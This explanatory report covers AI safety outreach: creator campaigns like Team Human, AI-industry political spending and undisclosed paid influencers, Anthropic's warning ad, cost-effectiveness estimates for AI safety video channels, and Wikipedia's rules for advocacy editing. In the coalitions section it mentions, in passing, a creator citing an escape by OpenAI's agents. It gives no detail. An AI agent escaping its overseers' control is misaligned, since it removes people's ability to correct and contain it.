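*The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger from superhuman AI, has probably reached more people through its trailer than through the film itself. The trailer, which features Ladish prominently, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by the time the Inquirer wrote about him. A trailer is short and free to watch, and its makers choose the most frightening moments to sell tickets, so some viewers will remember those moments without ever hearing the film's argument. Smaller productions, such as Michael Trazzi's documentary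 about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, serve narrower purposes. Trazzi also posts videos on TikTok.

### Coalitions

In October 2026 dozens of creators agreed to ask their followers to sign the same statement at the same time, or at least to lend their names to the request. The YouTube creator Drew Spartz founded the campaign, Team Human, with Mario Joos and Oliver Gilpin, and the Center for AI Safety supported it. The two-sentence statement on the campaign's website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. The form asks for a postcode so that the campaign can also send each signature to the signer's own representative.

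The campaign advertises more than 300 million subscribers, of whom 83 million follow the engineer Mark Rober. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that the total counts some people more than once, since many follow several of the channels, and that it doesn't count signatures. It doesn't measure views of campaign videos either, because a creator can join the list without making one. The Center for AI Safety named only three creators as examples of those who had published a video: Lindsay Nikole, Kyle Hill and Spartz's channel Species.

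The creators signed the statement for different reasons. The maker of Joseph's Machines cited the escape of OpenAI's agents, which fits the statement well. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation, and Nikole mentioned the environment and the loss of critical thinking. An international slowdown might help with all of these concerns, but a legislator could satisfy Hoyos with a labelling rule alone.

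People who sign the statement may also be counted as supporting more than it says. The statement calls for a slowdown, but further down the page the campaign says it joins those who want no smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents. The campaign also wants governments to track specialised chips and set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Diario TI makes a similar point about the lists of supporters that the campaign cites, which include more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. Those employees asked the American government to help develop the means to slow AI down, a weaker request than a conditional ban.

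The Pro-Human Declaration seeks signatures from organisations first and individuals second. The coalition asked Ekō, a campaigning group, to gather signatures from the public. Ekō's petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is much angrier in tone than the institute's films. It accuses Elon Musk and Sam Altman of using the world as a laboratory, and it mentions surveillance, addicted children and energy bills as well as AI that might "wipe us out". Organisations that share a campaign can each present it to their own supporters in their own way, and nobody controls the whole message.

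In September, the Center for AI Safety announced a song contest with $25,000 in prizes. First prize went to a folk song about what people lose when machines make art, and second prize to a song about handing over more and more of one's life to AI. The song that came third was about the Center's central worry, that we will build something we can no longer control.

### What the industry spends

Campaigners on the other side have far more money but have spent most of it on candidates rather than on changing people's minds about AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave to political groups before the midterms. That is over twenty times the cost of Protect What's Human, but the total includes Anthropic's money, which went to the side that favours regulation.

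*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, which opposes rules that would "constrain" innovation, received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. It also reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit on the opposing side. OpenAI has denied funding Leading the Future, although the group is often described as OpenAI's.

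Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas for being one of the movement's warriors. Public First's network did much the same. A voter could watch dozens of these ads without learning that AI companies had an interest in the races.

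Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. If so, the industry avoided the subject because the public already disliked AI, which in one sense helps campaigners for regulation. But it also meant that voters heard no argument about AI from the best-funded groups in the election.

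Build American AI, a nonprofit that receives money from Leading the Future, campaigns on AI. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and its allies later put the number close to a million. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, about a dollar a name, on advertisements that asked people to leave their contact details and help America beat China. A rival dismissed the list as "vaporware", but cryptocurrency companies had earlier used a similar list to present their demands as those of ordinary voters. Team Human also gathers names to show to politicians. People came to join the two lists in different ways, which a legislator can't easily see from the totals alone.

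The industry's supporters have also used creators. WIRED reported that marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the scripts suggested talking about the race with China while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they didn't want to make their family videos political.

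In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link the network to several anonymous accounts that mocked its opponents with lewd jokes. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It switched from general jokes to AI around the time the group began campaigning. It quarrelled constantly with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-described AI sceptic who started posting about AI the same day it did. The timing is suggestive but doesn't by itself prove who ran either account.

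### Do viewers know who paid?

According to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter's feed*, American consumer-protection rules require creators to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a post, and TikTok bans paid political content from creators. Neither rule is easy to apply here. A video about Chinese AI or about losing control of AI is political if it ends with a demand on Congress, but it could also pass for science or lifestyle content.

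AI safety groups have fairly good formal disclosure policies. The Future of Life Institute requires its grantees to disclose its support. Team Human says that it paid no creator to sign, and that the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors AI safety videos, which creators must label. Viewers still have to check which appearances are paid, because a creator might appear on an unpaid list one week and in a paid video the next.

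The clearest disclosure failures are on the industry's side. One lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers marked a post about American innovation as an advertisement without naming the advertiser. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports that a line about a partnership with Build American AI was later added to the post. Viewers who see an advertising label without a name know that somebody wants to persuade them, but they also need to know why.

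Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a larger operation with less disclosure. Model Republic traced the links in posts on X and found over 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI, mostly without saying so. The links passed through a tracking address that it connects to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or sign-up. Most of the articles defended the industry or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". The evidence of payment is indirect, and Model Republic has ties to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies. But it also reports that three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI, which a purely partisan investigation might have left out.

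### Do creators understand what they repeat?

*Zebras all the way down*, an unfinished draft on the blog fromjason.xyz, criticizes Green's video with ControlAI in detail. When Green quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, he left out the word "extinction". The blogger suspects that the word embarrassed Green. He also complains that nearly everything in the video came from Anthropic, ControlAI and the Center, which he regards as loosely connected groups with a shared agenda.

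The omission matters because the scientists had signed a startling statement, and viewers heard one that almost nobody would dispute. Green may have wanted to avoid frightening people, and given his doubts about extinction, he may have preferred not to repeat the claim. The complaint about sources is harder to judge. A presenter who covers a different science every week depends on whoever briefs him, and the sponsor is the obvious person to ask. He would have to seek out the many experts who, according to the Inquirer, see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger.

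Trying to hold people's attention can also make it harder to give them an accurate understanding. Spartz has moved from news about AI to stories about how a superhuman system might take over the world, because he thinks stories appeal to a "primal" emotion. A story has to follow one course of events and make it vivid, so viewers may mistake a possibility for a forecast. This problem is worse where firms pay by the click, as Urban Legend does, because creators earn nothing extra for getting the argument right. A training programme at least gives creators several weeks to ask questions, although they could still make an honest mistake without breaking the bootcamp's ban on neglectful misinformation.

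### Is an AI company's warning marketing?

On 9 July 2026 Anthropic released a film that looked more like a campaign against AI than an advertisement for it. It opens with a burning house, followed by facial-recognition footage, a person sleeping on the street and rows of gravestones. Voices ask whether anyone can trust AI and who will "hit the brakes" if necessary. It then turns hopeful and ends on the slogan "There's Hope in Hard Questions". Dir.bg's *Новата реклама на Anthropic предизвика критики с апокалиптични послания за AI (видео)* (2026) reports that the film aired during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland, so it reached many people who had not looked for the subject.

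Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) presents the film as part of an effort to learn what the public hopes and fears. The company had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users, and it asked viewers to send in their hardest questions. It promised to report publicly on what it did about them and where it fell short. Sending a question takes a viewer very little effort, and Anthropic remains in charge of the answers.

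The film was poorly received, at least online. Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire and looked for a misspelling in the account's name. NDTV's *Thought It Was Satire* (2026) reports that marketing professionals told each other people would remember the graves and forget the message, but it also quotes a viewer who found the film truthful and beautiful. The film had 3.3 million views on X within days. The reactions of Altman, who runs a competitor, and of people who post about advertisements are weak evidence of what football fans thought.

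Some analysts thought the film used a familiar technique. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* compares it with tobacco companies that admitted the harm of cigarettes while selling safer products, and with banks that admitted their failings after the 2008 crisis. Admitting the danger makes a company look more honest than its rivals, and warning that AI might be overwhelmingly powerful also suggests that the company's product is good. Critics added that the film's question about the brakes is awkward for Anthropic, because in February it dropped its promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards.

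The film was certainly marketing, but its warning could still be true. Anthropic's founders worried about the technology before they had a product to sell, and a public frightened of AI may demand rules that cost the company money, though the company might gain if those rules burden smaller competitors more. Watching the film can't settle the company's motives, but people can check what Anthropic gives up when safety conflicts with its business. Evidence from researchers who don't work for an AI company is a better guide to whether the danger is real.

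The suspicion also affects campaigners who have nothing to sell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, denies that advocates warn about AI to help the companies, but thinks many are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Spartz and Green both relied on Anthropic's research in videos meant to alarm people about AI. A sceptical viewer who has seen the burning house may reasonably wonder whether those videos are also advertisements.

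## What does public attention cost, and what does the measure miss?

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) estimate in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that a dollar spent on a good YouTube channel about AI safety buys between two and a half and five hours of weighted viewing time. They wanted to compare AI safety projects by how much good a dollar does and publish their calculations, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They started with videos because views are public and anyone can judge the finished product. Neither is a disinterested judge, since Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety videos among other projects, and Abramovitch makes grants through it.

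### How the study counts attention

A **viewer minute** is one minute that one person spends watching a video. Abramovitch and Chen multiply viewer minutes by three weights to get **quality-adjusted viewer minutes**, and then divide by cost:

*score = (views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost*

- *Audience (Qa)* is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence, money or talent. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, but Abramovitch would give perhaps a billion to an audience made up only of the American president.
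- *Fidelity (Qf)* combines how important the content is with how well the video gets it across. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If four minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles, that video scores 1/4.
- *Message (Qm)* runs from 1 to −1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. Someone who most wants viewers to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give the call to pause 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible might get −1.

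Abramovitch wrote a program that collected each video's views and length from YouTube, and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. When creators sent him their own figures, he used those instead. He counted unpaid work at its market price, since otherwise a channel could look cheap because its maker was living on savings. For example, he put the cost of Drew Spartz's channel at $200,000, with $100,000 for spending and $100,000 for a year of Spartz's time.

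Abramovitch also subtracted a channel's advertising and sponsorship income from its costs, so a channel can score higher without reaching more people. *Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast about AI, cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so the study counted its cost as $250,000. If it had earned $700,000, its score would have been five times as high with the same audience, and if it had broken even, its score would have been infinite. He concedes that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas. Net cost is the right figure for a donor deciding whom to support, but it doesn't measure the full cost of producing attention.

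### What the channels scored

Spartz's channel, listed as AI Species, and Cognitive Revolution ranked among the best, along with well-produced videos of five to 30 minutes. The good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, came eighth, and Doom Debates, a talk show about the danger from AI, came third from bottom. Abramovitch and Chen concluded that long podcasts and very short videos were less cost-effective, although Cognitive Revolution is a podcast that ranked well partly because of its sponsors.

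Michael Dickens, who commented on the study, re-ranked ten channels without the weights. He first used views per dollar, then a score that combined views and minutes, with 1 for a channel that was average on both.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Views and minutes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
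| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's TikTok clips fall from first place to fifth when the ranking counts minutes. AI Species and AI in Context, which belongs to 80,000 Hours, rank high on both measures.

Abramovitch and Chen argue that these are good prices by comparing them with other ways to spend a dollar. Paying people the world's average wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy ten viewer minutes. Promoting an existing video on YouTube or buying a Super Bowl slot would get about eight. The comparison is a little unfair, because the channels' 150 to 300 minutes include weights and these figures don't. The study raises the Super Bowl figure to 24 by giving American viewers a weight of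 3, but Abramovitch later suggested that income would justify a weight of 7 for the average American, which would raise the figure to more than 50. Even then, the channels would provide about three times as many weighted minutes per dollar at the bottom of their range.

*A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, from the San Francisco venue Mox, cites a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar as a reason to pay 20 emerging creators for three months. But the study measured what established channels had achieved on average, and a new creator may do much worse. Jamie Harris, another commenter, pointed out that anyone judging video-making as a whole should also count the channels that collapsed or never found an audience. Abramovitch warned that he had measured averages, not the effect of the next dollar, and that his results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

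### A worked example

William Kiely, a reader of the study, tried the method on *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. It had 507,000 views and lasts 27 minutes. If the average viewer watched a third of it:

*507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer minutes*

The film had won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute. Kiely didn't know whether the prize covered Shepherd's costs and time, but if it did, the film produced 228 viewer minutes per dollar. However, Trazzi believes that Shepherd spent less than $20,000 in cash, perhaps less than $10,000, and that the total would be higher with her time included.

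The table below shows how much the answer depends on such guesses. The higher costs and the weights are invented for illustration. The weights are 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for message, which multiply to 2.

| True cost | No weights | Invented weights | Each invented weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 228 | 456 | 57 |
| $60,000 | 76 | 152 | 19 |
| $100,000 | 46 | 91 | 11 |

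Halving one weight halves the score, but halving all three divides it by eight. Two people who disagree only moderately about each weight could therefore reach opposite funding decisions about the same film. The result also depends on how much of a video people watch. Trazzi says people watch about 12% of his most popular podcasts. At that rate, *Writing Doom* would produce 82 minutes per dollar on the original budget.

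### How wrong were the inputs?

Several creators disputed their figures, sometimes by a factor of ten. Trazzi's TikTok was originally listed at 18 viewer minutes per dollar. Trazzi had sent Abramovitch his views but not his watch time, so Abramovitch had estimated it. When Trazzi added up the minutes himself, he got about 4.15 million, or 160 per dollar using Abramovitch's preferred cost figure.

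The weights made a further tenfold difference. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined weight of 0.1 because he thought that TikTok viewers were a weaker audience and that clips from other people's interviews conveyed little. Trazzi replied that most of the watch time came from clips several minutes long and that 61% of his audience was over 35. He settled on a weight of 1 after the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda persuaded him to lower it from 2. So the same clips score about 2 with the original data and weight, and 160 with Trazzi's, which would put them among the good channels.

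The Future of Life Institute's podcast had the opposite problem. Abramovitch divided 17 million views by a budget of $500,000, but Trazzi found that those views were for the institute's whole channel, including popular films about killer drones and nuclear war. Trazzi counted only about a million for the podcast, which would lower its figure from about 35 views per dollar to two. Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted the whole channel's views and said he was waiting for the institute's own numbers.

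He was right to publish early and invite corrections, because creators would otherwise have had little reason to send their data. But some entries in the ranking came from creators' accounts and others from guesses, so a gap between two neighbouring channels may reflect only the difference in sources.

### Robert Miles and Rational Animations

Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. Everyone named Robert Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch therefore gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, against 4 for Rational Animations. The weight raises Miles's viewer minutes per dollar from about 32 to about 380, based on the study's first estimates of 31.6 million viewer minutes and $1 million in costs.

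Trazzi objected that people name Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who show their face. The sample is also a problem, because Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 respondents at Mox or at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and the other four already worked in AI safety. Asking people in that community how they got there can identify channels that have recruited someone, but it can't show what fraction of a channel's viewers joined. It also favours older channels, since a student who discovered Rational Animations last year has hardly had time to change careers.

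Abramovitch replied that Miles's weight should, if anything, be higher. Many of his viewers come from Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and are young people who enjoy technical problems. Trading firms pay a lot to advertise to similar audiences on mathematics channels, even though those channels aren't especially large. This is a better argument than the survey because it concerns the whole audience, not just the few who turned up in San Francisco, but it doesn't settle whether the right number is 12 or 5.

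The study also used Miles as the benchmark for fidelity and scored every other channel at 0.5 or less. Rational Animations therefore had a combined weight of at most 2, so a minute of Miles's videos counted for at least six minutes of Rational Animations.

Even so, Rational Animations came eighth with or without the weights. Trazzi was surprised that the channel with the most views and, in his opinion, the best production ranked so low. Abramovitch answered that it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. That is a fair answer about cost, but people may keep watching an explainer for years after its makers have paid for it, and a count taken on one day leaves out those future views. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, made a similar complaint about growing channels. Abramovitch refused to give credit for expected growth because every creator would claim some.

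Miles also disputed the study's figures for his own work. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He reported 46 million viewer minutes on his channel, estimated another 97 million for his appearances on Computerphile, and concluded that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include unpaid time. Miles's estimate is probably too high, since his grants don't cover the years when he funded himself, and Computerphile bore costs and supplied an audience for his appearances there.

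### Is every minute worth the same?

Counting minutes gives the hundredth minute that someone watches the same weight as the first. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour, although the second would produce more viewer minutes (240 million against 200 million). He argued that the low rank of short videos followed directly from the choice of unit and so wasn't a finding.

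Abramovitch was unsure about Kaufman's choice but said he would prefer the hour if five or six million people watched it. He thinks later minutes are worth only slightly less than earlier ones, because people rarely act on a one-minute video and often need years of contact with a subject before they change careers. Spartz supported him by pointing out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a long one, which suggests that short videos influence people less. But Spartz makes long videos himself, and the price gap per minute must be smaller than the gap per view because a view of a long video lasts longer.

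Both sides may be right about different goals. The study gives the same score to one minute with each of a hundred people and a hundred minutes with one person. If a campaign wants people to have heard of AI risk, most of the benefit comes from the first minute with each person, but if it wants recruits, the hundred minutes with one person may well be more valuable.

### Watching and acting

A commenter called lilly compared viewer minutes to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out, when what matters is how many people avoid malaria. Abramovitch largely accepts this. He says he wants to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments, and uses minutes as a proxy because they are easier to count.

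View counts may be a poor substitute for measuring what viewers go on to do. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, describes a Siliconversations video that urged viewers to email their representatives through ControlAI's website, which the video said took 17 seconds. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, by Trazzi's account, produced many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views. Trazzi attributes the difference to the Siliconversations video being entirely about sending the email.

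Trazzi proposes replacing minutes with the share of viewers who do what a video asks. He would also add weights for originality and for filling a gap in what other creators offer. The share of viewers who act is an improvement because evaluators can count it, but the two weights would give them more to disagree about. The measure would also favour videos that ask for something easy, such as sending an email. A channel that persuaded ten people to become researchers would look like a failure beside one that generated 2,000 form letters. Trazzi acknowledges that some videos are only an early step towards a career change that takes years.

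The records of AI in Context's first two long videos, from 2025, show a little of what viewers did next. One dramatises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies soon build superintelligence, and the other is about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, calling itself "MechaHitler". By December, according to 80,000 Hours:

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
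| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |

These figures come to about 525 viewer minutes per dollar for the first video and 145 for the second, before any weights are applied. The team had expected the first to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. At 50,000 views, with the same average viewing time, it would have produced about three minutes per dollar, which is worse than a Super Bowl advertisement. An average based on a few successes this large is a poor guide to how the next video will perform.

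Roughly one new subscriber for every 50 views is evidence that some viewers wanted more, but subscribing takes only one click. 80,000 Hours did not report how many viewers changed jobs, wrote to a politician or took a course, and its video team said it did not yet know how much impact it was having. It guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. On that range, the first video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of one hour of reading. 80,000 Hours considers even the high figure good value compared with its other programmes, but the hundredfold range is probably a more accurate summary of current knowledge than a single score.

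### What would a better study measure?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which promotes coverage of the danger in traditional media, already measures beliefs as well as reach. Its founder reported that, according to surveys, 22% of people who saw its material had lastingly changed their minds, and he put the total at 1.8 million people. He admitted that the estimate of how many had seen it, based mostly on circulation figures, might be too high. People who answer a survey about an article have also usually paid it more attention than people leafing through a newspaper.

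A better study would randomly assign people to watch either a video about AI risk or an unrelated one of the same length, as experiments on persuasion do. It would question both groups again months later about what they understood, how much they cared and what they had done. Researchers could then calculate the cost per additional person who acted, without having to decide how much a minute of Rational Animations is worth compared with a minute of Miles's videos.

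If 1% of the comparison group would write to a representative anyway and the video raised this to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Career changes are so much rarer that a study of that size would probably miss any effect on them.

People in an experiment also watch because someone asked them to, whereas YouTube viewers can leave after ten seconds. 80,000 Hours, which promoted the AI 2027 video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, could get around this fairly easily. For a future video, it could send the link to a random half of the subscribers and compare how many from each half applied for careers advice over the following year. The result would apply only to newsletter readers, but it would include those who ignored the link, as most people in any real audience do.

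## Why edit Wikipedia, and what do its rules allow?

Adding a paragraph to Wikipedia takes an evening and no money, whereas a well-produced video about AI risk can cost over $150,000. Some people in AI safety therefore think of editing as unusually cheap outreach. It also reaches people who look up "AI alignment" because they already have a question about AI, unlike most of SciShow's viewers when Hank Green's sponsored episode appeared. But Wikipedia's volunteers have spent 25 years developing rules against promotional editing.

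### The argument for editing

Brian Tomasik's *The value of Wikipedia contributions in social sciences* (2013) is an early argument for editing Wikipedia. Tomasik, who writes essays on how to reduce suffering, noticed that Wikipedia articles tend to appear at the top of search results, even when the subject has an official page, and that they drew more readers than his own website. In figures he added in 2015, pages on his site averaged about three views a day, while the Wikipedia articles he had created on insect euthanasia and the welfare of farmed insects got about 12 and eight. Twelve views a day is only about 4,400 a year, far fewer than a popular video gets, but Tomasik was mostly summarising papers he would have read anyway.

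He also argued that readers take Wikipedia more seriously than a lone blogger, partly because other editors can challenge whatever he adds. In a 2014 poll, the British public trusted Wikipedia's contributors more than even the most trusted journalists.

Some of Wikipedia's readers may have influence. The people who wrote its article on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) expected journalists, policy staff and students to start there. They also thought that a field without an article looks less credible to outsiders. Both ideas are plausible, but they are the writers' impressions and were not measured.

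The rest of the argument is that few experts edit Wikipedia, because universities award tenure for publications and hardly anyone gets credit for an encyclopedia article. Tomasik supposed that a journal article takes ten months of work, and that someone else could summarise tens or hundreds of existing studies in that time. Writing 20 summaries would then do more good than writing the article if each summary is worth more than 5% of a new study. With 200 summaries, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

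Lack of credit may not be what keeps altruists from editing, though. Tomasik asked an effective altruism group on Facebook why its members didn't edit. Of the 48 votes, 13 were for "I've never thought about it", ten were for having better uses of time and only one was for the lack of credit. Those ten may be right, since Tomasik recommended editing mainly to people who already know the material or are reading about it for other reasons.

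When Lance Bush wrote *Low-hanging fruit* (2013) for LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, Wikipedia's article on existential risks covered AI poorly. But it had a section on Mayan doomsday forecasts and Isaac Newton's predictions about the end of the world.

Wikipedia's readership has since begun to shrink. Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* reports that human page views in some months of 2025 were about 8% lower than in 2024, which Wikimedia and outside researchers partly blame on AI-powered search. An 8% fall doesn't weaken the argument much, but *LLMs science communication and Wikipedia* (2026) points out that people who get Wikipedia's content second-hand may not know where it came from, so they are less likely to become editors.

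### Which articles are worth improving?

Effective altruists who recommend editing suggest five criteria for choosing an article:

1. *Pageviews.* More readers are better.
2. *Audience.* An article on population ethics has few readers, but an unusual share of them may be students and researchers who will use what they learn.
3. *Topic.* It matters more that people understand global catastrophic risk than that they know which way round to hang toilet paper, which also has an article.
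4. *Room for improvement.* A short or outdated article is easier to improve, especially if there are good sources that nobody has used.
5. *Language.* English articles usually get ten to a hundred times as many views as their counterparts, and translators often work from them. When Tomasik compared the articles on artificial intelligence, the English one got 3,500 to 4,000 views a day and the German one about 300.

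Multiplying these factors can produce very large differences. If one article gets 1,000 times as many views as another and its subject is ten times as important, improving it is worth 10,000 times as much, other things being equal.

Other things are rarely equal. Widely read articles tend to be better already, so an editor can usually add less to them. The calculation also assumes that the edit survives and that visitors read it. A fuller version would be:

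*value = views per day × share who read the passage × days it survives × benefit per reader*

The team that rewrote the article on AI alignment kept it concise because, according to *Wikipedia as an introduction to the alignment problem*, most Wikipedia readers spend less than a minute on a page. They can read perhaps 250 words in that time, so few will reach a sentence far down a long article.

Suppose one person adds a sentence to the article on artificial intelligence, which gets 4,000 views a day, and another adds one to the article on roboethics, which gets 60. (These are roughly the view counts Tomasik found.) The first article is long and busy, so let's say that 5% of visitors reach the sentence and that somebody replaces it after 30 days. On the quieter article, 30% reach the sentence and it lasts two years.

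*Artificial intelligence: 4,000 × 0.05 × 30 = 6,000 readings*

*Roboethics: 60 × 0.3 × 730 ≈ 13,000 readings*

The percentages and durations are invented, but they show how a nearly 70-to-one advantage in views can become a disadvantage. The same corrections would reduce a 10,000-fold advantage to about 70-fold. So the advice to choose carefully is sound, even if the size of the multiplier isn't to be taken literally.

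There is little evidence on how much of what people add to Wikipedia survives. Tomasik estimated that by June 2014 other editors had removed about 4% of what he had contributed since November 2013. That is a low rate, but it covers only about seven months and one careful editor, who often wrote about obscure subjects. Vipul Naik, another editor whom Tomasik quotes, preferred to write about organisations, books and people because general overviews attract "edit wars", in which editors repeatedly undo each other's changes. But newcomers to AI safety often need a general overview most.

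### What can go into an article?

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires articles to represent the significant published views fairly and in proportion to their prominence. An article on existential risk from AI can report that prominent scientists have warned of extinction, but it must also report that other experts find this implausible. An editor can't state as fact that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, even if she believes it.

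Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires a **reliable source** for any claim that someone might challenge. A reliable source is published, has a reputation for checking facts and is preferably independent of the subject. This rule makes AI safety harder to cover because much of the field's early thinking appeared on blogs. If an argument about deceptive AI exists only as a LessWrong post, editors usually can't cite it, even if everyone in the field knows it. Once the same argument appears in a peer-reviewed paper, they can cite the paper.

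Editors also can't publish original research, which includes drawing conclusions that don't appear in their sources. Suppose one paper finds that AI systems are becoming more capable and another finds that existing safety methods work less well on more capable systems. An editor may report both findings but can't add that the danger is therefore growing unless that conclusion appears in a reliable source.

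Wikipedia has specific rules for forecasts, which matter to AI safety because the field is concerned with a disaster that hasn't happened. Under the policy "What Wikipedia is not", editors may include predictions by reliable experts as long as these don't unduly favour one point of view, but they may not add their own. An article could report that the experts cited by Bengio and colleagues disagree about extinction, but it couldn't include an editor's estimate of when people will lose control of AI.

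A subject must be notable to have its own article, which means it has significant coverage in reliable sources independent of it. A new campaign group covered only on its own website would not yet qualify. A commenter on Bush's post warned that a concept discussed in fifteen thousand blogs may count for less than one discussed in fifteen substantial academic texts. Editors can still describe a minor concept in a section of a broader article. Notability has probably become much easier to establish since newspapers began to cover AI safety regularly.

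### Who can edit, and how?

Somebody who is frightened of AI may edit articles about it. According to Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, beliefs and desires can bias an editor but aren't a conflict of interest, which comes from a person's roles and relationships. In the guideline's example, a judge married to one of the parties in a case has a conflict even if she would rule fairly. So an employee of ControlAI has a conflict when editing the article on ControlAI, but a worried student with no ties to it doesn't.

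Experts are welcome to edit Wikipedia articles in their own fields. An alignment researcher can edit the article on alignment and, within reason, cite her own work. But if she adds many references to her own work and none to anyone else's, other editors will treat them as spam.

Campaigners are in a more difficult position because, under the same guideline, people who edit articles while involved in a campaign "in the same area" may have a conflict of interest. A volunteer who organises PauseAI's protests might therefore have one when he edits an article on AI regulation, even though he is unpaid and the article isn't about PauseAI. Editors use common sense to judge how close a tie has to be, so they can reasonably disagree about his case.

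People with a conflict of interest should disclose it and propose changes on the article's **talk page**, where editors publicly discuss its content, instead of editing the article themselves. Someone without the conflict can then check the wording and look for independent sources. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it can be slow, because requests about little-read articles often get no answer.

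Paid editors face stricter rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, changed its terms after a 2013 investigation into Wiki-PR, a firm that sold edits to its clients. Paid editors must now disclose who pays them, on whose behalf they edit and any other relevant affiliation. If the Future of Life Institute gave someone a grant to improve the article on superintelligence, the recipient would have to name the institute, and Wikipedia strongly discourages such editors from changing the article directly. Funders therefore can't easily copy the arrangement that worked on YouTube, where they pay a creator who labels the video as sponsored. Wikipedia does make some exceptions, such as a "reward board" where people can openly offer incentives for improving articles, usually to one of its official quality grades.

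Wikipedia's policy "What Wikipedia is not" also bans advocacy and recruitment, including for good causes. An article on loss of control can describe what campaigners want, but it can't urge readers to email their representatives. People promoting a cause "should use a forum other than Wikipedia".

Editors also may not canvass, which means recruiting outsiders to sway a discussion. Editors settle disagreements by discussion, and three or four extra people can change the outcome on a quiet talk page. Team Human can ask millions of followers to sign a statement, but asking them to argue for keeping an article about the campaign would break the rule.

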